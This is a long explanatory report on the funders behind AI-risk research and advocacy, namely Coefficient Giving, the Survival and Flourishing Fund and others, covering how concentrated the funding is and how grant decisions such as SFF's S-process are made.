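# Funding networks in the rationalist and effective-altruist communities and their influence on AI-risk advocacy

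## The communities, their donors and AI-risk advocacy

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the research, policy work and commentary that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Most of the largest donors belong to, or have supported for years, the effective-altruist and rationalist communities, which overlap. Both communities now come up in debates about AI policy. In October 2026, an AFP explainer in The Standard reported that many people in the Trump administration blame effective altruism for spreading unfounded fears about AI, while its supporters see it as a rational way to do good.

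### Effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its ideas began with a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would agree that a passer-by ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people ought also to make larger sacrifices to save lives in foreign countries. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. The movement has since taken on other causes. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports it, told AFP that its three main causes are now global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI falls under global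 catastrophic risk, so a donor's total giving to EA causes can be far larger than their giving on AI.

The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, the forum he launched in 2009. Its members are concerned with how to reason clearly, including how to weigh evidence, put probabilities on uncertain claims and correct for known biases in human judgment. They are also concerned with AI, which Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s could wipe out humanity if it became far more intelligent than people. He wrote his essays on reasoning partly so that more people would think well about that danger.

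Many people belong to both communities. Effective altruists start with the moral question of what to do with their money and working lives, and may spend decades on malaria without forming an opinion about AI, while rationalists start with a question about thinking and need not give anything away. Both tend to rank human extinction among the most important things to prevent. They also share a long history, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky, cited as one reason for appealing for money on the main EA forum in 2025. Its staff conceded in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that most donors there want measurable results, which MIRI does not promise, and said they were writing for the few who like long shots.

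Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its proponents argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. If all three claims hold, extinction is much worse than the deaths it would cause directly, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. Many critics dispute the third claim, doubting that anyone can foresee the effects of their actions across centuries. Longtermism helped to move EA attention towards AI, but AI-risk advocacy does not depend on it, since someone who expects dangerous systems within twenty years can worry entirely on behalf of people already living.

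### The early money

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the first organisation to raise money for this work, is older than LessWrong and the main EA charities. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Yudkowsky was then writing about how to build a superhuman AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists "Coding a Transhuman AI" among his papers from 1998 to 2002. The emphasis on danger grew later. The institute took its present name, MIRI, in 2013.

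Two technology investors stand out among the institute's early backers. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI that the institute ran from 2006. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, supported the whole field for longer. Kahn (2020) judged in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor, including Elon Musk.

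MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, which its staff last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in direct gifts over the institute's lifetime and Tallinn with almost the same amount, $1,631,447. But MIRI counts the Thiel Foundation as a past supporter, meaning that it gave less than $500 in the preceding five years. Open Philanthropy, which began donating later, had given $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much as either.

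Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of charity evaluation. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna asked GiveWell for guidance as they launched a foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell and Good Ventures then created GiveWell Labs, whose staff could look for giving opportunities in any field. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the staff began exploring global catastrophic risks in 2013, renamed the project the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. As a limited liability company, the new organisation was free to support more than registered charities. Its funding for AI safety began in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. By late 2019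 it had directed nearly $1 billion in grants across all its causes.

Two smaller grant programmes started in the same period. The Centre for Effective Altruism set up the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017, mainly to make small grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Tallinn. Sam Bankman-Fried was also a large donor for part of 2022, until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

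### The OpenAI grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant from these years went to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that staff expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. They reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, the few laboratories at the frontier would influence the outcome far more than organisations that worked only on risk, and OpenAI and DeepMind looked like the strongest candidates to be among those laboratories. A close relationship with one of them would let Open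 Philanthropy press for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), learn about the field from inside and give safety work more standing. The staff were also less worried about making OpenAI dependent on a single funder because it had other large sources of money.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

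People close to the community soon criticized the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI-safety grants combined. Even MIRI's award that October, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) put at $3.75 million over three years, was an eighth as large. Hoffman's main argument was that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from the deal, most obviously the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety.

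A later reply in an EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, says that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, invited Open Philanthropy in without needing its money. If so, the grant did not create OpenAI, contrary to what some critics have suggested, and Hoffman's argument about endorsement is, if anything, stronger. It is harder to say what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". A comment in the same thread credits Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but adds that a single director's influence is difficult to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

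### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

*The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by Coefficient Giving's director of communications, gives several reasons for dropping the name Open Philanthropy. For most of its history the team had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and many outsiders treated the two as one. The team now wanted to attract other donors. People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. Finally, the word "open" suggested more transparency than the organisation now offered. In the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but this "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew.

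Funding figures support the first reason. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied more than $100 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and Tuna put the 2025 total at over $200 million in the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. But the two pooled funds that the organisation offers as its main examples deal with lead poisoning and economic growth, so they are weak evidence that its AI grants now come from many donors.

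Coefficient Giving's grants have become harder to trace since it replaced its central grants database with separate, incomplete lists for each fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that itself channels money to AI-safety projects, notes that the lists omit a $160 million grant announced in July 2026.

### Research and advocacy

AI-safety research studies how AI systems behave and how to make them safer. AI-risk advocacy is public, political or media work that aims to persuade people that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that something should be done about it. The same donors pay for both, and researchers and advocates often know each other. A funder who biases research may leave people with false beliefs about a technical matter, whereas the concern with advocacy is more often that one side has the money to reach far more people than the other.

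Timaeus is a research group that studies how neural networks acquire their abilities during training. It began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four "regrantors", people to whom Manifund had given budgets for making grants on their own judgment. Manifund's appeal for donations, *Regranting in 2026*, presents Timaeus as a success story because it later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received the $160 million.

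The Digital Media Accelerator, an advocacy programme run by the Future of Life Institute, pays people who make videos and other content about AI safety. Tallinn co-founded the institute, which is a nonprofit. In September 2026 it told applicants that it was prioritising content about the industry's race to replace humans, the growing harms from advanced systems, and the risk of losing control of them. Manifund lists the programme in the same digest as the funders of laboratory research.

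MIRI does both research and advocacy. It began as a research institute and describes its mission as developing formal tools for designing and analysing AI systems safely. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Donations towards MIRI's general costs support both kinds of work.

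Budget figures for AI safety seldom separate advocacy from other work. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving's AI-safety work includes tests of dangerous capabilities, research on detecting misbehaviour in AI systems, think tanks that work on policy, journalism about AI, and training for people who want to enter the field. A total such as the $409 million that Manifund attributes to Coefficient Giving for 2025 covers much of this range, so it cannot be used to estimate spending on advocacy.

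Critics, too, often fail to distinguish research from advocacy. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described research organisations, forecasting centres, conferences and web forums as parts of one "insular universe" funded by Moskovitz and other rich donors. That may be a fair description of the social world, and the article made the serious charge that its members ignored outside experts, including those who had long studied bias and privacy. But a charge of insularity needs different evidence for a mathematics group than for a media campaign. Defenders can exploit the same confusion by answering questions about lobbying with examples of laboratory work.

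### Who gives and who decides

A grantmaker chooses recipients, often with money that belongs to someone else. The ultimate donor is the person whose fortune funds the grant, however many organisations the money passes through.

One chain of funding starts with Moskovitz and Tuna, who put part of their fortune into Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no staff, so Coefficient Giving's employees investigate and recommend its grants. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety and also makes grants to individuals. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 of these grants, worth $9.15 million. The application for its smallest programme takes about fifteen minutes, and a decision follows in about five days. Applicants may never have heard of Good Ventures, and no one can trace a particular grant to a particular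 fortune with certainty, because BlueDot has raised $71 million in all and mixes Coefficient Giving's money with that of other donors.

The roles are unclear even in the organisations' own records. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "recommended" the $30 million grant to OpenAI, but Good Ventures wrote on its website that Open Philanthropy had "awarded" it. MIRI's list of contributors has Open Philanthropy at the top and omits Moskovitz and Tuna. It also lists Tallinn separately from SFF, which he has financed since its start. The two entries total about $5 million, roughly three times the amount listed under Tallinn's name alone.

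The ultimate donor does not necessarily make the decisions. Tuna has said that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that on AI safety she "didn't fully feel the urgency" that her colleagues did. By her account, she came to share the grantmakers' conviction as the technology advanced and because she trusted the people closest to it. Donors who delegate can still withdraw their money, however, and grantmakers and grantees have reason to keep that in mind.

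Disputes about this money concern three questions. The first is how the grants work in practice, along with the friendships, marriages and shared houses that accompany them. The second is what the political critique amounts to. It comes both from officials on the right and from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who group these communities with several older techno-utopian movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The third is how much knowing who paid for a claim about AI should affect how readily people believe it.

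## Who pays for AI-risk work, and how concentrated the money is

In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety that Manifund could count. Its share will probably be closer to half in 2026. Its giving has more than doubled, but several smaller funders have grown faster, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has started making grants.

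Both percentages are based on the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, which has figures for thirteen funders. Its compiler took some of these figures from the funders' announcements and estimated the rest. Most of the numbers for 2026 are plans or projections.

### The funders and their sums

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share of 2025 | 2026, expected ($m) | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
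| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
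| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **566.2** | | **1,852** | |

Longview advises rich donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that gives to animal welfare as well as AI. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses contributions from major AI companies and their employees. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, allocates donors' money using a method similar to SFF's. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one staff member. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR fund, which spends it over three to seven years. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

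The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are the easiest to confirm. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put that year's expected total at $34.92 million, and the 115 grants it lists for its 2026 main round add up to $63.13 million. Longview's figures are harder to confirm because the $60 million for 2025 comes from a staff member's post, and the $200 million for 2026 was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin estimated about $350 million for Longview in 2026 by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website over the first half of the year.

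### Measuring concentration

Concentration means the extent to which a few funders account for most of the money. The simplest measure is the largest funder's share, but that ignores how the rest is divided. Economists often use the Herfindahl index instead. They square each funder's share and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one funder supplies everything and 1/n if n funders supply equal amounts. Because it squares each funder's share, large shares count much more than small ones. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's squared share is 0.722², or 0.52, and the seven other funders with recorded giving add about 0.02, for a total of 0.54. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's squared share is 0.29, the OpenAI Foundation's is 0.018 and Longview's is 0.012, and the total for all funders is about 0.33.

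Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. By that measure, the field went from the equivalent of 1.8 funders to 3. It remains very concentrated. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 0.18 is highly concentrated, although regulators chose that threshold for sellers rather than grantmakers.

Much of the apparent fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. It had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. Without the Foundation's $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share of 2026 funding would be 62% and the index would be 0.42.

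### How far the figures can be trusted

Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. These overlaps are small. Removing BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund entirely would raise Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total by only two percentage points, to 56%.

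Coefficient Giving's share depends more on which of its grants are counted. Manifund reached a total of $409 million by adding $324.3 million from the fund devoted to AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, both taken from public lists. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations), which lowers its share to 69%. Filling in the blank entry for Astralis has a similar effect. Astralis said that it deployed more than $30 million in its first eighteen months, and if it had spent $30 million of that in 2025, Coefficient Giving's original share would also have been 69%. It is therefore fair to say that Coefficient Giving provided about two-thirds to three-quarters of the funding in 2025.

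Other funders' totals also include money for causes besides AI. About $29 million of SFF's 2025 grants, or 86%, went to work on AI, and about $2.5 million went to biosecurity. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics. The AI figure could be about $1 million higher or lower, because some recipients work in more than one field.

The public lists are a very poor measure of Coefficient Giving's size in 2026. As of 1 November, they showed $286.9 million for the year from its two funds, which would suggest that it supplied about a quarter of the field's money. But Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million to AI work in August alone.

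Coefficient Giving's forecasts of its own grants also rose quickly in 2026. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money later. Coefficient Giving then estimated, in a description of its catastrophic-risk teams, that the year's grants for AI and biosecurity together would be around $1 billion. By September it was on track to grant more than $1 billion for AI alone, and had already committed another $150 million or more to biosecurity. The $1 billion in the table now looks slightly low.

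### Counting by ultimate donor

The table counts grantmakers, so it treats two organisations as independent even when the same person finances both. This shared financing makes little difference to the overall share in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving's AI staff, projected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. Moskovitz is also paying $29.03 million of SFF's main round, and Lightcone Commons' launch announcement listed him as contributing about $5 million to its first round. His and Tuna's fortune accounts for about 56% of the 2026 total when those sums are included.

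Good Ventures' share for 2025 is less certain because Coefficient Giving also directed about $200 million from other donors. Even if all of it had gone to AI, Good Ventures would still have supplied more than a third of the field's money. Its actual share must be a good deal higher, since some of the outside money went to other causes.

Tallinn was SFF's only funder in 2025. In the 2026 main round, he is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz is paying 46% of the total, so an organisation that once relied on SFF for money that didn't come from Moskovitz may now receive mostly his money.

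FAR.AI, a research group that studies the robustness of AI systems, is an example. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it named five principal supporters for 2025, including Coefficient Giving and SFF, and said that a diverse funding base would protect its independence. At the time, Coefficient Giving and SFF drew on separate fortunes, Moskovitz's and Tallinn's. In SFF's 2026 round, however, Moskovitz is paying $771,000 of FAR.AI's award and Tallinn about $104,000.

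Applicants still benefit when one donor gives through two channels, because different people choose the recipients. Outside evaluators make SFF's recommendations, while staff make Coefficient Giving's. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, an EA Forum post from 2024, listed most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, among the work that Open Philanthropy was not funding. Two years later Moskovitz paid $166,000 through SFF for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network, more than four times Tallinn's contribution. The number of grantmakers is therefore a better guide to how many separate judgments an applicant can seek, though the number of fortunes behind them shows how exposed the field is to one person's change of mind.

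### Money from outside the network

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 AI-safety projects in 2025. Its wider AI programme leans towards useful applications and faster progress, so it is hard to describe as part of the effective-altruist movement. It is linked to the network through the head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund, who sits on the advisory board for its safety programme. The Packard Foundation, an older Californian philanthropy, is further from the network. It has made two grants, together worth $450,000, for meetings between leading scientists from different countries, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page.

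Governments also pay for research, but Manifund does not count their money in its totals. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. The fund's other backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody has published how much each contributed. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

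The Future of Life Institute is the most important omission from the table. It has its own wealth, from a large gift of cryptocurrency made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* values the gift at $665.8 million, though it is machine-written and a weak authority for an exact sum. If the figure is roughly right, this one gift was larger than the total Manifund counted for the whole field in 2025.

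The institute passes on little of this as grants. In 2025 it made eight, worth $7.08 million in total, about 1% of the reported value of Buterin's gift. The largest were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. It also gave $1 million to HITRECORD, a media company. These figures do not measure the institute's influence, because they exclude whatever it spends on its own staff and campaigns. A gift of this size can fund a public campaign for years without money from Coefficient Giving. Funding for advocacy, as opposed to research grants, is therefore probably less concentrated than the table suggests.

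### What AI companies spend

Neither column includes the pay of safety researchers employed by AI companies. Most of these companies do not publish safety budgets that would allow a direct comparison, but their outside contributions are easier to see. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised five years of computing time, which it valued at $250 million, for safety and security research in Britain. That is $50 million a year, slightly more than the first Lightcone Commons round, which was in cash. Mercor, a company that sells training data for AI, has committed $5 million.

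Salaries give a rough idea of how much AI companies spend on their own safety work. In his Coefficient Giving letter, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that some of the people the organization tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at large AI companies. If companies employed a hundred such people at $2 million each, they would spend $200 million a year, as much as Longview hoped to direct in 2026. Company money may therefore make up a substantial part of all safety spending, in which case Coefficient Giving's share of the total is well below its share of philanthropic funding.

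Far more money goes to AI capabilities, meaning what the systems can do, than to safety work. The largest technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. The thirteen funders' combined expected giving for 2026 equals a few per cent of what one such company spends. Coefficient Giving is therefore a dominant funder of independent safety work, even though its spending is very small compared with the AI industry's. Critics who call the movement lavishly funded and supporters who call it tiny are often comparing it with different things.

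### What a refusal means

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares the funding situation to a monopsony, a market with one buyer. His test is whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the largest one left, and he thinks that many organisations have no such alternative. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars runs an advisory firm for large donors and manages a small fund, and he warns readers that he would benefit if they followed his advice to spread their money.

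Most of the money for AI-risk work is not open to general applications. Funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give about $852 million in 2026, up from $157 million in 2025. But the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work, Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered. Only six of the thirteen funders accept general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million, some of it from Moskovitz, which is 8% of the total including Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving runs open calls for particular kinds of project, but it finds most of its grantees through its own research.

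A refusal from Good Ventures can also make other donors' money less valuable to an organisation. Coefficient Giving has explained that many of the strongest grantees want only a minority of their income to come from one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. A rejected organisation gets no such match. The 2024 EA Forum post estimated that groups in areas Good Ventures did not support could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic capital, and that in a recent SFF round they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher. Good Ventures has since gained larger rivals, so those estimates describe an earlier market.

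A project can go unfunded for reasons other than its merits. In the comments on Coefficient Giving's recruiting post, a past SFF evaluator named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked how they could still be short if money was plentiful and grantmakers scarce. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that a group might want other donors, might have good uses for more money that still fell below the funder's standard, might have discovered a new need soon after its last grant, or might be waiting for staff to look at it. In some cases, the grantmaker added, Coefficient Giving held private information that counted against a group. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, so a small donor who assumes that every funding gap reflects a negative judgment will sometimes be wrong.

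None of this establishes that Coefficient Giving tells its grantees what to say. A grantee may anticipate a funder's wishes without any instruction, or ignore them and keep its grant, and we can't tell which from shares of funding. The figures also don't show that Coefficient Giving pushed other donors out. It has offered to match their gifts, and it began funding the field when few others would. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that research groups such as Redwood, which helped to investigate a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026, would not exist without philanthropy. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it fits the history of early grants better than the idea that one donor outbid many others.

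Adding funders who can each act alone makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded, because it needs to persuade only the most optimistic of them. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. Lewars accepts it as a serious objection, especially in AI safety. He answers that it is a reason to prefer a handful of large, professional funders who consult each other over hundreds who do not, and that a single dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

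## How grant decisions are made

The main funders of AI-risk work choose their grants in different ways. At Coefficient Giving, salaried staff choose the grants, while Longview's advisers recommend grants to rich clients. SFF and Lightcone Commons ask outside evaluators, many of whom work in the field, and use a formula to combine their opinions. Manifund gives individuals budgets to spend as they see fit.

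| Funder | Who chooses | What an applicant submits | Time to a decision | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff | Often nothing; otherwise a response to an open call or a general application | Up to three months for some calls | Incomplete lists of grants |
| Longview | Staff recommend, clients decide | Usually nothing | No figure | Little beyond totals |
| SFF | Outside evaluators, weighted by the funders | A long form | About five months | Most grants, with amounts by group of evaluators |
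| Lightcone Commons | Outside evaluators, weighted by the funders | Four short sections, or nothing | About two months | A report on the round; funders and evaluators can publish more |
| Manifund | Regrantors and individual donors | A public proposal | Days | Everything on the platform |

Typical grant sizes also vary widely between funders. By Manifund's counts, Coefficient Giving's grants for AI and general catastrophic risks averaged about $1.8 million in 2025. SFF's averaged about $550,000 in its 2026 main round, and projects on Manifund received about $42,000 each in the first ten months of 2026.

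### Staff and advisers

Coefficient Giving has 119 people working on grants, 43 of them on AI teams. Most grants begin with the staff's own research, but organisations can also answer open calls. In autumn 2026, two of the calls covered training, events and other ways of bringing people into the field. Another, Project Tailwind, invited founders to propose new AI-safety organisations and offered from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a large expansion. The team responsible for building the catastrophic-risk field also takes general applications for relevant projects that fit none of the calls.

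Some calls for applications require only a short first submission. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team asked for no more than 500 words in the first stage of a 2026 call, which Scott Alexander advertised to his blog's readers in *Open Thread 428* (2026). But personal connections can matter before anyone applies, because staff can only research groups they have heard of, and people they already know are an obvious source of names.

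Longview advises only clients who give at least $1 million a year, though its private funds are open to donors giving more than $100,000. It sometimes invites proposals but had no call open on 1 November 2026, so a new organisation depends on Longview's ten-person AI team noticing it. Outsiders can see few of the resulting grants. Longview has said that its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but Manifund found no comparable figure for its other funds.

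### The S-process

Jaan Tallinn decides how far to rely on each of about a dozen evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, rather than picking SFF's grants one at a time. Software then works out what the recommenders would do with his money. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process".

Applicants to SFF start with an online form, which they also use to request a Speculation Grant, a quick award outside the main timetable. About 40 "Speculators" each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants. According to SFF's guide to the 2026 round, Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, who can stay anonymous, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

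A Speculation Grant also guarantees entry to the main round. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add applications without one, but rarely do. In practice, an applicant has to convince one Speculator before evaluators will seriously consider the application.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, works with the funders to list possible evaluators, then invites those evaluators. Six serve on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, which SFF added in 2024. The Freedom Track is for work against concentrated authority, and the Fairness Track is for work that uses AI to help people with little power. Evaluators on any track can consider any eligible application. They can also encourage organisations to apply, and some did so publicly in 2026. Liron Shapira, a broadcaster on AI risk and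 a Main Track evaluator, urged his audience to apply in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026).

Each evaluator then estimates what money is worth to each applicant. A marginal value function gives the value of one more dollar to an applicant that already has a certain amount. It normally falls as the amount rises, because a group pays for its most useful work first. Evaluators enter the value of the first dollar and the point at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and they can bend the line between the two. If they leave it straight, the function is

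u(x) = u₀ × (1 − x/z)

where x is the money already allocated, u₀ is the value of the first dollar and z is the sum at which the value reaches zero. Only the proportions matter. An evaluator who doubles every u₀ directs exactly the same grants as before, so no one gains influence by using bigger numbers.

The evaluators read each other's notes, discuss the applications and revise their functions. The funder studies the notes and recordings of the discussions, then draws a similar function for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. The software allocates the budget in small portions. It assigns each portion to the evaluator whom the funder rates highest at that moment, then to the applicant whom that evaluator rates highest. Both ratings then fall, so the next portion may go to a different evaluator or applicant.

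The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes one further participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, an artificial evaluator that SFF creates by averaging all the real ones with equal weight. The funder can also adjust the amounts at the end. In 2024, SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* introduced another route to funding, an Initiative Committee that makes grants on its own initiative, without applications.

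### How one evaluator can carry an applicant

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and hands it out $100,000 at a time. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, are considering a laboratory and a newsletter. They and the funder enter these values:

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's value for deferring to Ana | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Funder's value for deferring to Ben | 8 | 3 | 1 |
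| Ana's value for the laboratory | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Ana's value for the newsletter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's value for the laboratory | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben's value for the newsletter | 6 | 3 | 1 |

1. The funder rates Ana's first portion at 10 and Ben's at 8, so Ana directs the first $100,000. She gives it to the laboratory.
2. Ana's next portion is worth 7 to the funder and Ben's first is still worth 8, so Ben directs the second $100,000. The laboratory already has one portion, and Ben values another there at 4. He values the newsletter's first portion at 6 and funds the newsletter.
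3. Ana's 7 now beats Ben's 3. She directs the last $100,000 to the laboratory, where she values it at 9.

The laboratory receives $200,000 and the newsletter $100,000, although Ana thinks the newsletter is worthless. If the evaluators had averaged their scores, the laboratory would have received all $300,000, because its three portions would have scored 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5, and the newsletter's first portion only 3.

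Ana cannot stop Ben's grant by scoring the newsletter even lower, but the funder can by trusting Ben less. For example, if the value of deferring to Ben had started at 3, Ana would have directed all three portions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone likes, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*. The pattern shows in the 2025 results, where 30 of the 88 grants came entirely from the evaluators on one track. MIRI received $1,607,000 that year, of which the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 and the Main Track $46,000. Each track has several evaluators, so these figures do not prove that one person was behind any particular grant.

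### SFF's 2026 round

SFF had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its 2026 main round. It recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, after Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The Freedom Track accounted for $31.22 million of that, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

| Evaluators | 2025 estimate ($m) | 2025 result ($m) | 2026 estimate ($m) | 2026 result ($m) |
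|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean | – | 3.58 | – | 10.40 |

The tracks in this table classify evaluators, who can recommend anything. In 2025, Freedom Track evaluators directed $13.99 million, while applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million from all evaluators together. The 2026 figure therefore probably has more to do with which evaluators the funders trusted than with a sudden enthusiasm for projects about freedom. On average, each of the three Freedom Track evaluators directed $10.4 million, compared with $2.2 million for each of the six on the Main Track.

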